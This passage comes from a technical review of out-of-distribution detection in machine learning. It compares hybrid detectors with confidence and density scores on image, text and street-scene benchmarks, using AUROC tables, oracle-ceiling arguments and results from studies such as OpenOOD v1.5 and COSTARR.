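| Training data | Novelty | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.750 |
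| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.694 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.747 | 0.913 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.743 | 0.927 |

ViM beats the other three scores on far novelty with all four sets of training data, and its lead over energy ranges from 0.4 to 3.2 points. On near novelty, it does best only with CIFAR-10. With the other three sets, adding the residual to the energy makes near detection 3.8 to 5.9 points worse. Overlap in SSB-Hard cannot explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears with CIFAR-100.

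In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, ViM beat both of its components on every collection. Three of the four collections, OpenImage-O, Textures and iNaturalist, make up OpenOOD's far group for ImageNet, so the two sets of results agree better than they first appear to. Because Zhang and colleagues do not list the residual alone, their far results show that ViM beats energy but not that it beats the better component.

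Improving the classifier's signal can help more than adding a second signal. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before the network computes its logits, scored 0.774 on near novelty and 0.937 on far novelty with ImageNet, ahead of ViM on both. ASH, which also edits the features, scored 0.782 and 0.957. But those figures are for a ResNet-50, and both methods did much worse on vision transformers.

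The ranking also depends on which inputs count as familiar. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the ImageNet test in which corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of known classes all count as in-distribution. On near novelty, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608. GradNorm, the product of a softmax-based score and a feature score, fell only from 0.730 to 0.627, which put it ahead of MSP. An operator who wants to accept such variations of known classes could therefore prefer a different detector from the one that ranks highest on the standard test.

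Many newer studies compare hybrids with other hybrids. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines uncertainty from the logits with a class-by-class novelty score in feature space. Of the other hybrids tested, the one that came closest was a Mahalanobis score weighted by class probabilities, which could be over 80 times slower. Such comparisons help a designer choose between combinations, but they don't show whether a hybrid beats each of its own components.

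### The ceiling set by the features

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of novel images. Its performance is an estimate of how well any score based on those features could do.

Researchers divided the Mahalanobis score's error into parts by comparing the oracle with the score on all the features and on only the directions that work best for the novel collection. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.75 with all the features and 0.88 with the best directions, while the oracle reaches 0.92. Of the total error of 0.25, irrelevant features account for 0.13, features that do not separate the two groups account for 0.08, and other causes account for the remaining 0.04.

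For the vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the error that the oracle avoided. Li and colleagues then compared twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, from ResNet-18 to the much larger ViT-G/14 DINOv2. For every network, the oracle had a higher AUROC than any of the six scores tested, including ViM.

Confidence and the Mahalanobis score are both functions of the feature vector h, so no hybrid of the two can distinguish inputs that produce the same h. For example, if a fox and a cat produce the same h, every such hybrid gives them the same score.

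The ceiling is the AUROC of the density ratio of h, which the oracle only estimates. A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for known inputs, 3 for half the novel inputs and −3 for the other half. A linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 because the novel inputs lie equally on both sides of the known ones, while the distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.97. A hybrid could therefore beat the oracle in principle, though not the density ratio, and the error that no feature score can avoid may be smaller than the oracle's AUROC implies.

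*CORE* (2026) also traces the weakness of many hybrids to shared features. Its examples include NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images, and ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance. Both methods take their two signals from the full feature vector, so a problem such as a badly estimated covariance can damage both at once. CORE instead splits the vector into the part that the classifier's weights use and the part at right angles to it, then scores each separately.

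The design aims to make the two scores fail approximately independently. Splitting the features this way stops one score from repeating the other, but it does not guarantee independence. For instance, blur could weaken both parts of a photograph's features. Both parts also come from h, so the same ceiling applies, and CORE's method could bring a detector closer to it but not above it.

### Generative models with their own features

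The ceiling also applies to a normalising flow fitted to the classifier's frozen features, because the flow's density is a function of h. Joint training changes the encoder's features and therefore the ceiling. A generative model that takes the original image as input has no such limit. If a fox and a cat produce the same h but differ in their pixels, the generative model can still give them different scores, and so can a hybrid that includes it.

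A separate generative model may not make good use of the information that the classifier's features lack. Pixel densities respond strongly to texture and smoothness, and the diffusion model that Li and colleagues tested often failed on the Textures dataset. They did not combine its loss with classifier confidence, so their experiments do not show whether a separate generative model could help a hybrid exceed the limit set by the classifier's features.

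OpenOOD v1.5 cannot settle this either, because it leaves out detectors based on generative models. Zhang and colleagues explain that these detectors often need special architectures, had not been shown to work at ImageNet scale, and generally did worse than detectors based on classifiers. The benchmark therefore tests hybrids like ViM, which use one network's features in two ways, but not hybrids that combine two separate models.

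### Density and confidence on text

Text allows a cleaner comparison of two separate models. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which help determine its label, and background features, which do not. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, words such as "beautifully" are semantic, while "film" is background. A move from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift.

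If the background is independent of both the label and the semantic features, the probability of a text x with label y factors as

p(x | y) = p(semantic features | y) · p.

The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into p(y|x). A perfect classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on the background. The density p(x) depends on both background and semantic features, so it can reveal a shift in either, but harmless background variation can hide a semantic change.

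Arora and colleagues took confidence from RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and density from GPT-2, a text generator of similar size fine-tuned on the same texts. They measured density by perplexity, which is high when GPT-2 assigns low probability to the words of the input. The earlier summarisation example instead used the perplexity of a model's own output. The table gives AUROC for six of their 14 pairs, with the training data first.

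| Training data / novel data | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics / other topics | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four DBPedia classes / other classes | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 film reviews / Yelp business reviews | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews / Yelp business reviews | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI / Multi-NLI | background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
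| Multi-NLI / RTE | background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

DBPedia consists of encyclopedia entries, and RTE is another set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one entails the other. Confidence did better in both semantic comparisons, and perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 background comparisons. In the later test by Li and colleagues, BART's confidence was useless for detecting SNLI after training on Multi-NLI, which fits the same pattern.

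A low detection score for classifier confidence is not always a fault. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. An operator who wants correct labels has no reason to reject the Yelp reviews, but one who wants to detect a change in what customers write about would prefer perplexity.

The news topics also show that an oracle estimates a ceiling only for models with the same information. Arora and colleagues trained an oracle on 80% of the test data, using only which words each text contained. Its AUROC on the rest was 0.720, below the 0.789 of RoBERTa's confidence. RoBERTa had information the oracle lacked because it uses the context of words and was trained on far more text.

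Arora and colleagues recommend hybrids when both shifts occur together, but they did not test one. Their results allow a rough estimate of how well an equally weighted sum of the two scores might do, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for known and novel texts.

| Shift | Perplexity, average AUROC | Confidence, average AUROC | Calculated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
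| Semantic, 2 pairs | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Background, 12 pairs | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The calculated sum beats the better component on only six of the 14 pairs, but on average it does about as well as the better component for each kind of shift and far better than the worse one. An operator who knows which shift to expect is therefore often better off using one signal. The sum protects an operator who does not know from choosing the wrong signal, even though it would show little improvement on a benchmark that measures gains on each data set.

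This protection fails when one signal rates novel inputs as more familiar than known ones. Arora and colleagues also tested challenge sets, which are designed to expose weaknesses in language models. On numerical reasoning questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.758. Perplexity had only 0.275, because repeated phrases made the novel texts highly probable. The same calculation gives the sum an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. On sentence pairs built from antonyms, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.045, a reversal much like the one that image flows show on house numbers.

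The results show that classifier confidence and perplexity suit different data sets, but they do not show whether the two signals miss different texts within one data set. The difference in performance may also shrink as classifiers improve. When Arora and colleagues used larger models to tell IMDB reviews from Yelp reviews, confidence improved much more than perplexity and closed the gap. They suggest that the larger classifier had also learned some background features.

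### How much a better classifier achieves

Better training alone can produce gains as large as those once credited to hybrids. Vaze and colleagues kept the small network used in earlier studies of new-class detection, but they trained it for longer, altered the training images in more varied ways, and used a better learning-rate schedule. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1.

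The table compares two versions of their classifier with the old baseline and the published results of OpenHybrid, the jointly trained hybrid that scores inputs by feature density. The two CIFAR+ tests use four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as the novel ones.

| Score | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
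| MSP, old training | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| MSP, better training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |

OpenHybrid beat the old baseline, a classifier scored by maximum softmax probability (MSP), by 14.4 points on average. Training the classifier better, while still scoring it by MSP, cut that lead to half a point. Scoring it by maximum logit instead put it 1.2 points ahead of OpenHybrid on average, although OpenHybrid remained better on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

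Classifiers that were more accurate on the known classes were also better at detecting novelty. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. It was weaker across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, at 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Researchers who pair a density model with a more accurate classifier can therefore easily credit the density model for an improvement that came from the classifier.

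Vaze and colleagues also retrained some rival methods with their improved settings, including OSRCI. OSRCI uses a generative adversarial network to make images that resemble the known classes without belonging to any, then trains on those images as examples of novelty. Better training raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.699 to 0.872, but MSP with similar training scored higher on all six benchmarks, by 20 points on TinyImageNet, so the generated outliers did not help. This comparison is fairer than the one with OpenHybrid because both methods had similar training.

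The OpenHybrid comparison has two weaknesses. When Vaze and colleagues retrained OpenHybrid under their own settings, it did much worse than its published figures, probably because the original training used ten times as many passes through the data and batches ten times as large. The table therefore compares methods trained with different budgets. Vaze and colleagues also did not add a density score to their improved classifier, so their results do not show whether a hybrid could improve on it.

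Better training and better scoring can reinforce each other. In OpenOOD v1.5, a training method called AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, raised the near-novelty AUROC on ImageNet from 0.760 to 0.775 with MSP as the score and from 0.782 to 0.822 with ASH. ASH has no density model, but the result is a reason not to assume that other scores add nothing to a strong classifier. The failed replication of the deep hybrid model and the results of Vaze and colleagues mainly undermine the early evidence for large gains from hybrids.

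### Street scenes and wrong labels

Supporters of hybrids can point to tasks where uncertainty about known labels is common. In a street scene, a pixel on the edge of a car may belong to the car or the road. A classifier should have low confidence there, and an ensemble probably will too, even though neither class is novel.

*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports a higher AUROC for a hybrid than for the entropy of an ensemble. In three example scenes, the ensemble's high scores clustered around the edges of objects, while the hybrid marked novel objects more continuously. Three scenes are too few to establish how often this happens. This comparison includes an ensemble, which many tests of hybrids lack, but it does not test the hybrid against its own components. The ablation by Grcić and Šegvić did so for another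 street-scene detector and found that adding an outlier probability to energy worked better than using either alone.

The case for hybrids is also stronger when the operator wants to reject inputs the classifier has mislabeled as well as novel ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed COSTARR for this task. It compares an image's features with the average features of the class the classifier chose, both before and after multiplying each feature by that class's weight. It then multiplies this similarity by the classifier's largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

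Each detector's threshold was chosen using one set of known and novel images, and the detector was then scored on how often it correctly labelled known images or rejected novel ones in other sets. COSTARR beat MSP with all five networks on all four main novel collections. On NINCO, a collection whose makers checked it for overlap with ImageNet, its lead ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 points.

They also measured how much each signal contributed. The next table reports the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of novel images it accepts. A larger area is better, and it cannot exceed the system's accuracy on known images.

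| Network | Novel images | Maximum logit alone | Similarity alone | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | NINCO | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 0.682 | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | NINCO | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | iNaturalist | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Hiera-H | NINCO | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Hiera-H | iNaturalist | 0.783 | 0.855 | 0.856 |

Similarity accounts for most of COSTARR's lead over the maximum logit. Multiplying similarity by the logit added at most 0.009 and slightly lowered the result on two of the 12 combinations of network and novel collection. The gain may not come entirely from better rejection, because the version without the logit also used similarity to choose labels, so the two versions could label the same known image differently.

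Half of COSTARR's similarity already uses the classifier's weights, and the similarity is not a density. It also falls when an image fits its assigned class poorly, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the input is novel. The logit therefore has less to add than in the *SCOD* experiments, where Franc and colleagues combined confidence with a density ratio learned from examples of the novel images. That combination cut the loss by at least a third.
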